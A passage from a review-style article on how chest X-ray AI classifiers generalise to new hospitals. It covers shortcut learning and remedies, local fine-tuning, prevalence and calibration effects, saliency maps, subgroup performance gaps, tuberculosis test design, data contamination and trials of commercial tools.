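| Pneumothorax | NIH | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Cardiomegaly | Alicante | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pleural effusion | Alicante | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The shortcut explanation predicts this pattern of no change in-domain and a gain elsewhere. CheXNet's AUROC for fractures was 0.93 in-domain but close to chance at the NIH, so whatever it had learned to associate with fractures did not carry over. Even when trained on a fifth of the images, CheXDet beat CheXNet trained on all of them for fractures, nodules and masses at both external hospitals.

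CheXDet also used larger images (768 pixels against 512) and a different architecture. The larger images could explain part of its advantage, since the gains are greatest for small findings, which lose the most detail when an image is shrunk. But larger images should also have improved results on the internal test, where the networks performed equally well. The small gain for pneumothorax is not very surprising, because chest drains are a useful cue at many hospitals and a network that stops relying on them has little to gain in an ordinary external test.

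Luo and colleagues acknowledge that CheXDet still did worse outside its home institution, and they suspect that it too had learned some shortcuts. The method also takes a lot of radiologists' time. Two radiologists labelled each image, and a senior colleague reviewed their disagreements about the boxes.

### Freezing, rebalancing and separating features

Less demanding methods leave the images alone and change how the network learns from them. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) used the fact that a shortcut for one disease may not exist for a related disease. They wanted to detect heart failure using a deliberately skewed training set, in which every patient with heart failure was over 63 and every patient without it was younger. A network could get a perfect training score by estimating age, which is easy to do from an X-ray.

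Jabbour and colleagues first trained a network to detect pneumonia in patients among whom age and diagnosis were unrelated. They then froze all but its last layer, which has about a thousand weights, and trained that layer on heart-failure data in which age and diagnosis were linked. The last layer can recombine features learned for pneumonia, such as fluid in the lungs, but can't create new features for age. On 111 test patients among whom age and heart failure were unrelated, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for ordinary training. The network did worse the more layers they unfroze.

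Inácio and colleagues found that MedCLIP did best on children when only its last layer was trainable, but freezing left BioViL-T below chance. These results suggest that freezing preserves what the network learned first, so it helps only if those features already describe the disease. Jabbour and colleagues' test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients, so the gain of 0.18 was measured under a change in the age mix, not a change of hospital.

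*Feature disentanglement* is meant to remove the shortcut during training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tested several versions on CheXpert, with pleural effusion as the disease and the patient's sex as the shortcut. In the training set, 95% of the images showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one.

The network divides its features into two parts, z₁ and z₂, and must predict effusion from z₁ and sex from z₂. Training minimises

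classification loss + λ D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other and λ sets how much that matters. One choice for D, distance correlation, looks at every pair of images in a batch. It is high if images that lie far apart in z₁ also tend to lie far apart in z₂, and zero if the two parts are independent. Another choice estimates the mutual information between them. An adversarial method instead trains a second classifier to predict sex from the disease features, and adjusts the features until that classifier fails.

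Müller and Berens compared these methods with plain rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations (women with an effusion, men without) until sex no longer predicts the disease. The table gives the AUROC for effusion on CheXpert's ordinary test images and on a set where the link between sex and effusion was the reverse of the one in training. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from the disease features (50% is chance).

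| Method | Ordinary test | Reversed link | Sex identified from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing accounted for nearly all the improvement. Adding distance correlation removed much more information about sex but raised the AUROC by only 0.01, well within the variation between runs. Müller and Berens still favour the combination because it gave the most consistent results across their three datasets, one of handwritten digits and two of medical images. Their chest X-ray results fit the earlier evidence that a network's features can contain a shortcut that the network hardly uses for diagnosis.

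All these methods except freezing require knowing which images contain the shortcut, and hospitals rarely record that. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, reduce this burden by training a "teacher" network on a small set of images chosen to be free of the shortcut. A "student" network then learns from the full, biased dataset, with a penalty for differing from the teacher's predictions at the output and at intermediate layers. Boland and colleagues report that the student often did about as well as a network trained on clean data, including on images from outside the training distribution. But someone still has to know the shortcut well enough to choose the clean images.

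The skews in these experiments are also far stronger than in ordinary hospital data. For example, about half of the pneumothorax patients whose images Olesen and colleagues annotated had no chest drain. A method that corrects for a 95% skew may have much less to correct at a real hospital.

### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

Cooke and colleagues' method, RoentMod, targets classifiers' use of one disease as a shortcut for detecting another. Sick patients often have several findings at once, so a network can raise its score for pneumonia just because the X-ray shows an enlarged heart. RoentMod takes a real X-ray and a short text such as "right pleural effusion", and generates a new version of the image with that finding added. This produces images of the same chest that differ mainly in the disease.

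The researchers first used these images to test existing models. Adding a lung mass to a normal X-ray raised Ark+'s scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles, and ELIXR-B reacted even more strongly to some edits. Part of this reaction was correct, because radiologists often saw an enlarged heart in images edited to add something else. This happened in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other findings and in 92% of those for edema. The test is also weak evidence of how well a model works elsewhere. The NIH network reacted less than ELIXR-B but had a lower average AUROC in Alicante.

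Cooke and colleagues then trained a DenseNet on NIH images together with 136,000 synthetic ones. Its average AUROC over six findings was higher than the existing NIH network's, at 0.92 versus 0.84 on NIH images and 0.84 versus 0.81 in Alicante. Much of the improvement in Alicante came from hernias, and the score for masses was slightly lower. At Stanford, the new network averaged 0.72 over five findings, compared with 0.68 for the existing one. ELIXR-B, which had not trained on Stanford images either, averaged 0.75.

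The network improved everywhere, but the performance gap between the NIH and Alicante grew from 0.03 to 0.09. If removing shortcuts were the main benefit, the gain should have been greater outside the training hospital. The synthetic images may have worked mostly as extra training data, especially for rare findings such as hernia, which appears in only 191 of the NIH collection's adult PA images. They also introduced information from a second hospital, because the image generator had been trained on MIMIC-CXR. The baseline was a network that others had trained, so differences in the training procedure may account for some of the gain.

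### Should a network learn the local hospital's habits?

A hospital could also train the network further on its own images and reports. Cohen and colleagues argue against this because the network is "likely only adapting to the local biases in the data". If the hospital's radiologists tend to leave small effusions out of their reports, the network learns to ignore small effusions, and this looks like an improvement when the network is tested against the same reports.

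A tool should arguably match the practice it serves. If a hospital's doctors call a heart enlarged when it reaches 55% of the chest's width, a network that flags hearts at 50% will raise alarms they consider false. Local images also differ for reasons unrelated to doctors' habits, such as the scanners used and the diseases common in the area.

Both sides are right about different cases. Following the local cutoff for heart size does little harm because the cutoff is a convention, but a network that learns to repeat mistakes in the reports, such as overlooked effusions, gets worse. Local reports contain both conventions and mistakes, so we can't tell from a higher score against them which the network has learned.

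The Thai evidence has the same ambiguity. In *Local Adaptation Improves Accuracy of Deep Learning Model* (2020), Chamveha, Tongdee and colleagues trained one network on 705,184 X-rays from outside Thailand, and another on the same X-rays plus 421,859 from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok. On held-out Siriraj images, adding the local data raised the reported average AUROC from 0.848 to 0.914. (The 13 scores in the paper's table average 0.852 and 0.909, a slightly smaller gain.) Detection of pneumonia improved most, from 0.743 to 0.854, while detection of effusion hardly improved, from 0.977 to 0.985.

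A modified version of the CheXpert program extracted both the training and test labels for the Thai images from the hospital's reports. Chamveha and colleagues acknowledge that the closer match in labels, and not just in images, may have contributed to the gain. The pattern across findings fits this explanation, since hospitals apply the pneumonia label very differently but mostly agree on effusion. But the score for tubes, pacemakers and other devices also improved by 0.10, even though the presence of a pacemaker isn't open to interpretation. Either the devices look different in Thailand or the reports mention only some of them.

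With the local data, the average AUROC on the foreign test images fell only slightly, from 0.899 to 0.894. This suggests that the network had not swapped knowledge of disease for Thai habits, but it does not prove it, because a network that recognises the hospital can apply Thai habits to Thai images and other habits to the rest.

Testing against a second set of labels would help to separate the two. Fytas and colleagues did this in Cambridge and found that, after fine-tuning on local reports, a network agreed slightly more with the reports on consolidation but less with what radiologists saw on the images. That supports Cohen and colleagues, though it is a small change in one finding. For the later Thai system, Inspectra CXR, radiologists corrected the labels before training, which reduces the problem. The system still performed well at 13 other Thai hospitals, but Chamveha and colleagues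 didn't compare it with a foreign system there, so local training may not be the reason.

### Gains at hospitals that supplied no training images

Local training can't help hospitals that contribute no data. For the other methods, the table gives the average AUROC at these hospitals with and without each method.

| Remedy | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six datasets and a larger model instead of NIH data alone (Ark+, tested by Cooke and colleagues) | Alicante, six findings | 0.81 | 0.91 |
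| Boxes around lesions (Luo and colleagues) | NIH, three findings | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Boxes around lesions (Luo and colleagues) | Alicante, nine findings | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining on chest X-rays instead of general images (Inácio and colleagues) | Children, five labels | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic findings (Cooke and colleagues) | Stanford, five findings | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Synthetic findings (Cooke and colleagues) | Alicante, six findings | 0.81 | 0.84 |
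| Adding CheXpert to one institution's data (Luo and colleagues) | NIH, three findings | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Adding CheXpert to one institution's data (Luo and colleagues) | Alicante, nine findings | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The largest gains are 0.05 to 0.10. The evidence that a remedy worked by removing shortcuts is strongest for boxes, because they raised the external scores without raising the in-domain ones. Training on many datasets gives an equally large gain, but nobody has trained the same network on one, two and six datasets to measure how much the number of hospitals contributes. Combining the two remedies might give a larger gain than either alone, since the boxes came from one institution and Ark+ was trained without them.

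The table leaves out freezing, rebalancing and disentanglement. These methods raised AUROC by 0.18 to 0.39 under extreme artificial skews, but Jabbour and colleagues and Müller and Berens tested them only on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data.

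## What an out-of-domain test can tell a clinic

A higher AUROC at a new hospital is good news, but doctors and patients also need to know how likely an alarm is to be right and, when there is no alarm, how likely the classifier is to have missed something. AUROC doesn't measure either probability. Both depend on the clinic's own patients, who differ from the patients in a test run elsewhere.

### The same classifier at 34% and at 1% prevalence

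Inspectra CXR had an average sensitivity of about 82% and a specificity of about 96% at the 13 Thai hospitals that supplied no training images. Suppose a pneumonia classifier had the same sensitivity and specificity at two of the hospital systems that Zech and colleagues studied: Mount Sinai, where 34% of images had the pneumonia label, and Indiana, where 1% did.

| Per 1,000 patients | 34% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
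|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 340 | 10 |
| Cases found | 279 | 8 |
| Cases missed | 61 | 2 |
| False alarms | 26 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 91% | 17% |
| Share of patients without an alarm who have pneumonia | 9% | 0.2% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, but an alarm is nearly always right in the first and usually wrong in the second. In terms of odds,

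odds after an alarm = odds before × sensitivity/(1 − specificity).

The last factor is 0.82/0.04 = 20.5. It turns odds of 34 to 66 into about 10.6 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 into about 1 to 5. At 1% prevalence, specificity would have to rise to 99.2% for half of the alarms to be right. Many external test sets contain about as many sick patients as healthy ones. In such a set, 95% of this classifier's alarms would be right, but that figure doesn't predict how many would be right in a clinic where the disease is rare.

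The commercial product that Basar and colleagues tested in Turkey and Bulgaria shows the same effect. Among 940 patients, 37% to 57% of its alarms were false, depending on the finding. Across all seven findings, it raised 487 false alarms, about one for every two patients.

For nodules, the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 13% to 69% across the four hospitals, and prevalence ranged from 4% to 19%. If the product had kept its overall sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 89% at every hospital, that share would still have ranged from 23% to 62% because of prevalence alone. Differences in prevalence could therefore explain most of the spread, even if the product worked equally well at every hospital. All 940 patients had also needed a CT scan, so they were probably sicker than patients who come for a routine X-ray. A larger share of alarms would be false among those routine patients.

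### Probabilities from another hospital

Doctors wouldn't need this arithmetic if a classifier's probabilities were accurate, but those probabilities transfer poorly to new hospitals. Zech and colleagues plotted how often patients had pneumonia against the probability the network predicted. Accurate predictions would give a line with a slope of 1. For the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested on NIH images, the slope was 0.047, so when the predicted probability rose by ten percentage points, the actual rate of pneumonia rose by only about half a point. For the network trained on NIH images and tested at Mount Sinai, the slope was 10.4.

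If only the prevalence has changed, the correction is simple. It adds the same constant to every z, the number that the network converts into a probability:

constant = log(new odds of disease) − log(old odds of disease).

For a move from 34% to 1% prevalence the constant is −3.9, which turns a probability of 50% into 2%.

*Temperature scaling*, a popular calibration method, instead divides every z by a number T, the temperature, chosen to make the probabilities fit a set of labelled images as well as possible. A T above 1 moves all probabilities towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%. A probability of 50% stays at 50% whatever T is, so temperature scaling can't correct for a change in prevalence.

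Zhang, Lam and colleagues fitted temperatures for their two networks on the 202 Stanford validation images and applied them unchanged in Boston. The table shows the Boston results before and after scaling. Confidence is the probability that a network gives to its own answer, yes or no. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across 15 bands of scores.

| Network and finding | T | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error |
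|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.833 → 0.864 | 0.022 → 0.028 |
| ResNet-50, effusion | 0.746 | 0.721 → 0.764 | 0.181 → 0.181 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.791 → 0.819 | 0.049 → 0.046 |
| DenseNet-121, effusion | 0.764 | 0.702 → 0.741 | 0.100 → 0.105 |

Scaling made the networks more confident in their wrong answers in all four settings. For example, suppose a network misses an effusion with z = −1.5. It gives the effusion a probability of 18%, so its confidence in the wrong answer is 82%. Dividing z by T = 0.75 gives −2, which raises that confidence to 88%. The answer is still no, because dividing by T never moves a probability across 50%.

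A T below 1 raises a network's confidence in every answer, right or wrong, at any hospital. All four temperatures were below 1, so confidence was certain to rise in Boston. Zhang, Lam and colleagues present this as a danger of carrying calibration from one hospital to another, but the same temperatures would also raise confidence at Stanford. The calibration errors are better evidence about the effect of the move. They hardly changed, so the added confidence did not make the networks' probabilities more accurate in Boston.

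The low temperatures are probably partly due to the 202 images. Zhang, Lam and colleagues had also used these images to choose each network's best version, so higher confidence would seem justified on them. The change of labels could also lower the temperatures. If a tenth of the program's positive labels are wrong, a network trained on them learns to give even an obvious case a probability of only about 90%, which looks too cautious against the radiologists' cleaner labels.

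A classifier can be well calibrated for one finding and poorly calibrated for another. Before scaling, the ResNet's calibration error fell from 0.080 at Stanford to 0.022 in Boston for pneumothorax but rose from 0.100 to 0.181 for effusion.

### Spotting wrong answers without labels

A clinic has no labels for its new patients, so it needs another way to tell which of the classifier's alarms to distrust. Some products show a *saliency map*, a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the score. This is meant to help doctors dismiss an alarm when the map highlights the wrong area.

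Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea on their two NIH-trained networks. For every alarm, they divided the chest's share of the heat by its share of the image, and called this ratio enrichment. If the chest fills 60% of the image and holds 90% of the heat, enrichment is 1.5. They measured confidence by how far the score was above the threshold. For each measure, they then calculated an AUROC for spotting errors, which is the chance that a random correct alarm scores higher on that measure than a random false one. The table gives the results for the DenseNet.

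| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were false | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC of enrichment | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

The last row compares two error detectors fitted on NIH images. Both used confidence and how much the score changed when the researchers mirrored the image, and the second also used enrichment. The results for the vision transformer were similar, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain from adding enrichment above 0.011 for either network at any hospital.

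In Hanoi, enrichment made the DenseNet's detector worse because its relationship to false alarms had reversed. At the NIH, alarms with more of their heat on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely to be false, but in Hanoi they were more often right. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal comes from a different mix of findings. The NIH's labels may also contribute, since some of its "false" alarms are probably real findings missing from the labels.

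The way these maps work gives a further reason not to expect much from them. For a network like the DenseNet, adding up the heat M over all the cells of the map (H rows and W columns) gives

ΣM = HW(z − b),

where b is a constant. The map takes the evidence already counted in z and spreads it over the image. A confident false alarm has a large z, so there must be strong evidence somewhere, and it usually lies on the chest, as it does for a correct alarm.

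Confidence was a more useful signal. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's 1,160 alarms lowered the share that were false from 57% to 42%. This removed about 412 false alarms, but also 168 of the 504 correct ones.

Heatmaps did help in some tests. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detectors with labels from the new hospital, enrichment improved detection of *missed* findings by 0.02 to 0.05 in three cases. They argue that a hospital with labelled local cases should use them to reset its thresholds instead. The study involved no doctors, so it didn't test whether a radiologist could learn more from a heatmap than a single ratio captures.

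### Age, sex and race

A classifier can have a good average score and still perform poorly for some patients. Rafferty and Rajan compared their DenseNet161 networks' results by sex and age, using in-domain tests and AUROCs averaged over six labels.

| Dataset | Women | Men | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
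| PadChest | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Rafferty and Rajan attribute the lower scores to groups being underrepresented in the training data. This explanation fits CheXpert, where 66% of the patients are men and almost half are between 40 and 65, but not PadChest. Women are a slight majority in PadChest and 63% of the patients are over 65, yet scores were lower for both groups than for men and the middle-aged.

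Some of the differences between age groups may come from how AUROC works. PadChest's overall AUROC was 0.94, but its largest age group scored only 0.82. If older patients have more disease, a network can raise its overall AUROC by estimating age, much as it can by recognising the hospital. This advantage disappears when AUROC is calculated separately for each age group. This can't fully explain the differences, because the middle group scored higher than the whole dataset. Chance also matters, since only about 130 PadChest test images came from patients under 40.

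The same threshold can also produce different error rates in two groups with nearly the same AUROC. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested a cardiomegaly classifier on CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert with more information about the patients. The AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.85 for white patients. But the classifier missed a larger share of white patients with an enlarged heart (sensitivity was 43%, versus 60% for Black patients) and falsely flagged a larger share of Black patients without one (specificity was 89%, versus 94% for white patients).

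More accurate models don't reliably remove performance gaps between patient groups. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, adapted the foundation model RAD-DINO in three ways, and the most accurate version did not consistently have smaller gaps. Its features contained the most information about race, but the largest gaps appeared with features from the network's early layers, which contained the least. Checking how well a model can identify a patient's race therefore can't replace measuring its errors in each group.

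The CheXpert results by age, sex and race come from the training hospital and may not hold elsewhere. In Olesen and colleagues' study, the difference between men and women in pneumothorax detection depended on how many healthy patients of each sex had a chest drain, which depends on a hospital's patients and practice. A clinic would have to measure its own gaps between groups. To estimate sensitivity precisely, it would need about 140 positive images from each group instead of 140 in total.

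### Tuberculosis against healthy and sick patients

The choice of negative images can matter as much as the choice of hospital. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) tested tuberculosis screening on 12,200 X-rays from four public datasets. It used three medical models that accept images and text (CheXficient, MedSigLIP and BioMedCLIP) and a general-purpose one, OpenCLIP, all without further training. Each model compared the X-ray with written descriptions of tuberculosis and of its absence, and the score depended on which description fitted better.

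The TBX11K dataset separates healthy people from patients with other lung problems. Akhtar and colleagues compared the same 200 tuberculosis images first with 800 from healthy people and then with 800 from sick patients who didn't have tuberculosis. In VinDr-CXR, they compared 164 tuberculosis images with images showing no finding, pneumonia or a lung tumour.

| AUROC for tuberculosis | TBX11K: healthy | TBX11K: otherwise sick | VinDr-CXR: no finding | VinDr-CXR: pneumonia | VinDr-CXR: lung tumour |
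|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXficient | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Replacing healthy people with patients who had other diseases lowered the AUROC by 0.075 to 0.306, even though the tuberculosis images and the prevalence stayed the same. The medical models also tended to give patients with pneumonia or a tumour higher tuberculosis scores than patients with tuberculosis, as one would expect if the models partly respond to anything abnormal. The labels may exaggerate the problem, because radiologists labelled VinDr-CXR from the images alone and tuberculosis can look like pneumonia.

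If a share w of the negative images comes from healthy people, the overall AUROC is

w × AUROC(healthy) + (1 − w) × AUROC(sick).

MedSigLIP scores 0.80 on TBX11K with equal numbers of healthy and sick negatives. It would score 0.94 if 95% of the negatives were healthy, and 0.65 if all of them were sick. Each score is correct for a different mix of patients. The highest is relevant to screening people without symptoms, and the lowest to a chest clinic where nearly everyone has a lung problem.

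Relying on the model's most confident answers did not avoid this problem. Akhtar and colleagues ranked the images by MedSigLIP's confidence and calculated the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cutoff. This average was 2% when the negative images came from healthy people and 45% when they came from sick people.

The wording of the descriptions also affected performance. On TBX11K, CheXficient's AUROC was 0.80 with the main set of descriptions, 0.84 with wording in the style of a radiology report and 0.62 with a plain statement that tuberculosis was present or absent. Across the three main datasets, changing the wording made a significant difference in 21 of 48 comparisons. Test results for one set of descriptions therefore don't show how well the classifier would work with descriptions a clinic writes itself.

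Akhtar and colleagues also chose thresholds that gave 95% sensitivity on TBX11K's training images and applied them to four other sets of images. Only four of the 16 combinations of model and image set kept a sensitivity of 95%, and two of those were OpenCLIP, which reached it by flagging nearly everyone. CheXficient kept its sensitivity on VinDr-CXR, but it correctly cleared only one of the 210 patients with pneumonia, and none of the 73 with a tumour, of tuberculosis.

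A classifier can score poorly on outside images even when the negatives are easy. A ResNet-50 trained on TBX11K's labels had an AUROC of 0.999 on that dataset's validation images but only 0.629 on each of two outside collections, from Shenzhen in China and Montgomery County in the United States, where all the negative images are normal. MedSigLIP scored 0.91 and 0.98 on the same collections, so the images weren't unusually difficult. The ResNet-50 had evidently learned something that separates the groups in TBX11K but is of little use elsewhere.

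### Shared shortcuts and familiar test images

A classifier's external score stays high if it relies on a shortcut that works at both hospitals, such as detecting chest drains instead of pneumothorax. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam well at new hospitals, so a detector that relied on either could pass an external test. Testing at more hospitals doesn't reveal the problem if they all treat pneumothorax with drains. Scoring patients with and without drains separately would reveal it, even at a single hospital.

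A test at another hospital is also less independent if the model was trained on that hospital's images. CheXficient had the highest AUROC on VinDr-CXR for distinguishing patients with tuberculosis from all others (0.88, compared with 0.83 for MedSigLIP), but VinDr-CXR was part of its pretraining data. Akhtar and colleagues don't know whether the test images were included, and they treat the result as a test within a familiar dataset. Pretraining on VinDr-CXR didn't enable CheXficient to tell tuberculosis from pneumonia, and it may not explain the model's lead, since CheXficient also beat MedSigLIP on the Shenzhen images.

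For most large models, nobody outside the developer can check whether the test images were in the training data. All four datasets were public before these models came out, and some models' training data are private or include millions of figures from scientific papers. Akhtar and colleagues searched for overlap between three of the datasets and found 313 images with a near match in another dataset. After they removed these images and retrained the ResNet-50, its AUROC on the remaining Shenzhen images rose from 0.63 to 0.73, although two of the five training runs got worse. So removing possible duplicates doesn't always lower an external score. A clinic can avoid the problem by testing on its own new X-rays, because no existing model can have trained on them.

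### Commercial tools on live patients

Most tests of commercial products use old images and measure accuracy. Their designers must also choose which diseases to count. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two products on 1,707 X-rays from patients who had also had a CT scan. Only 55% of the 3,573 abnormalities on CT were visible on the X-ray, and the study calculated sensitivity for those alone. This is fair to the products, but a doctor might easily misread the result, because a product that finds 80% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others finds 44% of all the abnormalities on CT.

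One of the two products was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and effusions, and the other was more specific. A product's performance can also vary widely between findings, which an average doesn't show. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, the sensitivity of a system called ChestEye ranged from 25% to 100% across nine categories at one hospital.

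Some hospitals now run a product in shadow mode, testing it on their own patients before anyone acts on its results. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester did this with a system that looks for 124 abnormalities. The researchers compared how often each abnormality appeared in 1,282 patients with lung cancer and in 13,802 consecutive patients whose family doctors had requested an X-ray. They used these ratios and expert review to decide which abnormalities should move an X-ray up the queue.

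At the chosen settings, the system had a sensitivity of 96% for lung cancer and an estimated specificity of 79%, and 99.95% of the patients it did not prioritise were free of cancer. These figures imply that about 1% of the patients had lung cancer, so only about one in 24 prioritised patients would have it. That may be acceptable when an alarm only brings forward a reading that would happen anyway, but much less so if every alarm led to a CT scan. The sensitivity may also be somewhat too high if the researchers measured it on the same cancers they had used to choose the settings.

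Even an accurate system may not help patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English hospital trusts. Software flagged abnormal X-rays so that radiologists could read them first. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But among the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer, the time from X-ray to diagnosis did not fall significantly. Referral rates, the time to treatment and the stage of the cancers were also similar in the two groups.

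Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays requested by family doctors. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* points out that the trial changed nothing else in the patients' care. Saving half a day at the start could therefore help only if the later steps moved faster too. The trial did not test whether AI helps radiologists find cancers they would otherwise miss. The result still gives a clinic reason to ask where its delays and errors occur before it compares AUROCs.

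*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* is the protocol for another upcoming trial, in which sites start using AI at different times so that researchers can compare results before and after. In an external test on 1,092 X-rays, the trial's models had AUROCs from 0.81 for atelectasis to 0.96 for pneumothorax. Sensitivity for atelectasis was only 55%, and the protocol calls for testing at more institutions before clinical use.

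### One broad test or repeated local checks

Unlike a single clinic, a large test across many hospitals can include enough cases of rare findings, compare competing products on the same images and show how much results vary from place to place. That variation is more useful to a clinic than the average. In Basar and colleagues' study, the overall sensitivity for nodules was 77%, but it ranged from 58% to 83% across the four hospitals. A fifth hospital can't know in advance where in that range its own result will fall, or whether it will fall outside it.

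For this reason, Basar and colleagues want hospitals to validate such systems locally and keep monitoring them, even when the developer trained them on data from many hospitals. The product they tested has a CE mark, which lets its maker sell it in the European Union as a medical device, but its results still differed between hospitals. Akhtar and colleagues also cite the argument that assessment has to be repeated because no external test can guarantee performance at a future site.

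Local checks often rely on the hospital's own reports, which omit some findings, and a small local sample can be more misleading than a large test elsewhere. Some checks also cost much more than others. Counting how many alarms are correct adds little expense, because radiologists read the flagged X-rays anyway. In the 1% example, where 17% of alarms are correct, a hospital would need about 220 alarms, from about 4,500 X-rays, to measure that share to within five percentage points.

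The share of X-rays that raise an alarm is even easier to track, but harder to interpret. In the same example, it is 4.8%. If a new scanner lowered specificity from 96% to 92%, it would rise to 8.7%. But it would also rise to 8.7% if the classifier worked as before and the prevalence of pneumonia went from 1% to 6%, as it might in a bad winter. The hospital would have to check some of the alarms to find out which had happened.

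Missed cases are the hardest to monitor because a radiologist would find only about two cases of pneumonia among 1,000 random X-rays without an alarm. The findings that Chapagai and colleagues' networks missed tended to have scores just below the threshold, which suggests that a hospital could search more efficiently by having radiologists check more of the X-rays in that range and fewer of those with very low scores. It could then weight the results to estimate overall sensitivity. This requires the underlying scores, which Basar and colleagues did not have, so before buying a product, a clinic would need to confirm that the manufacturer will provide them.
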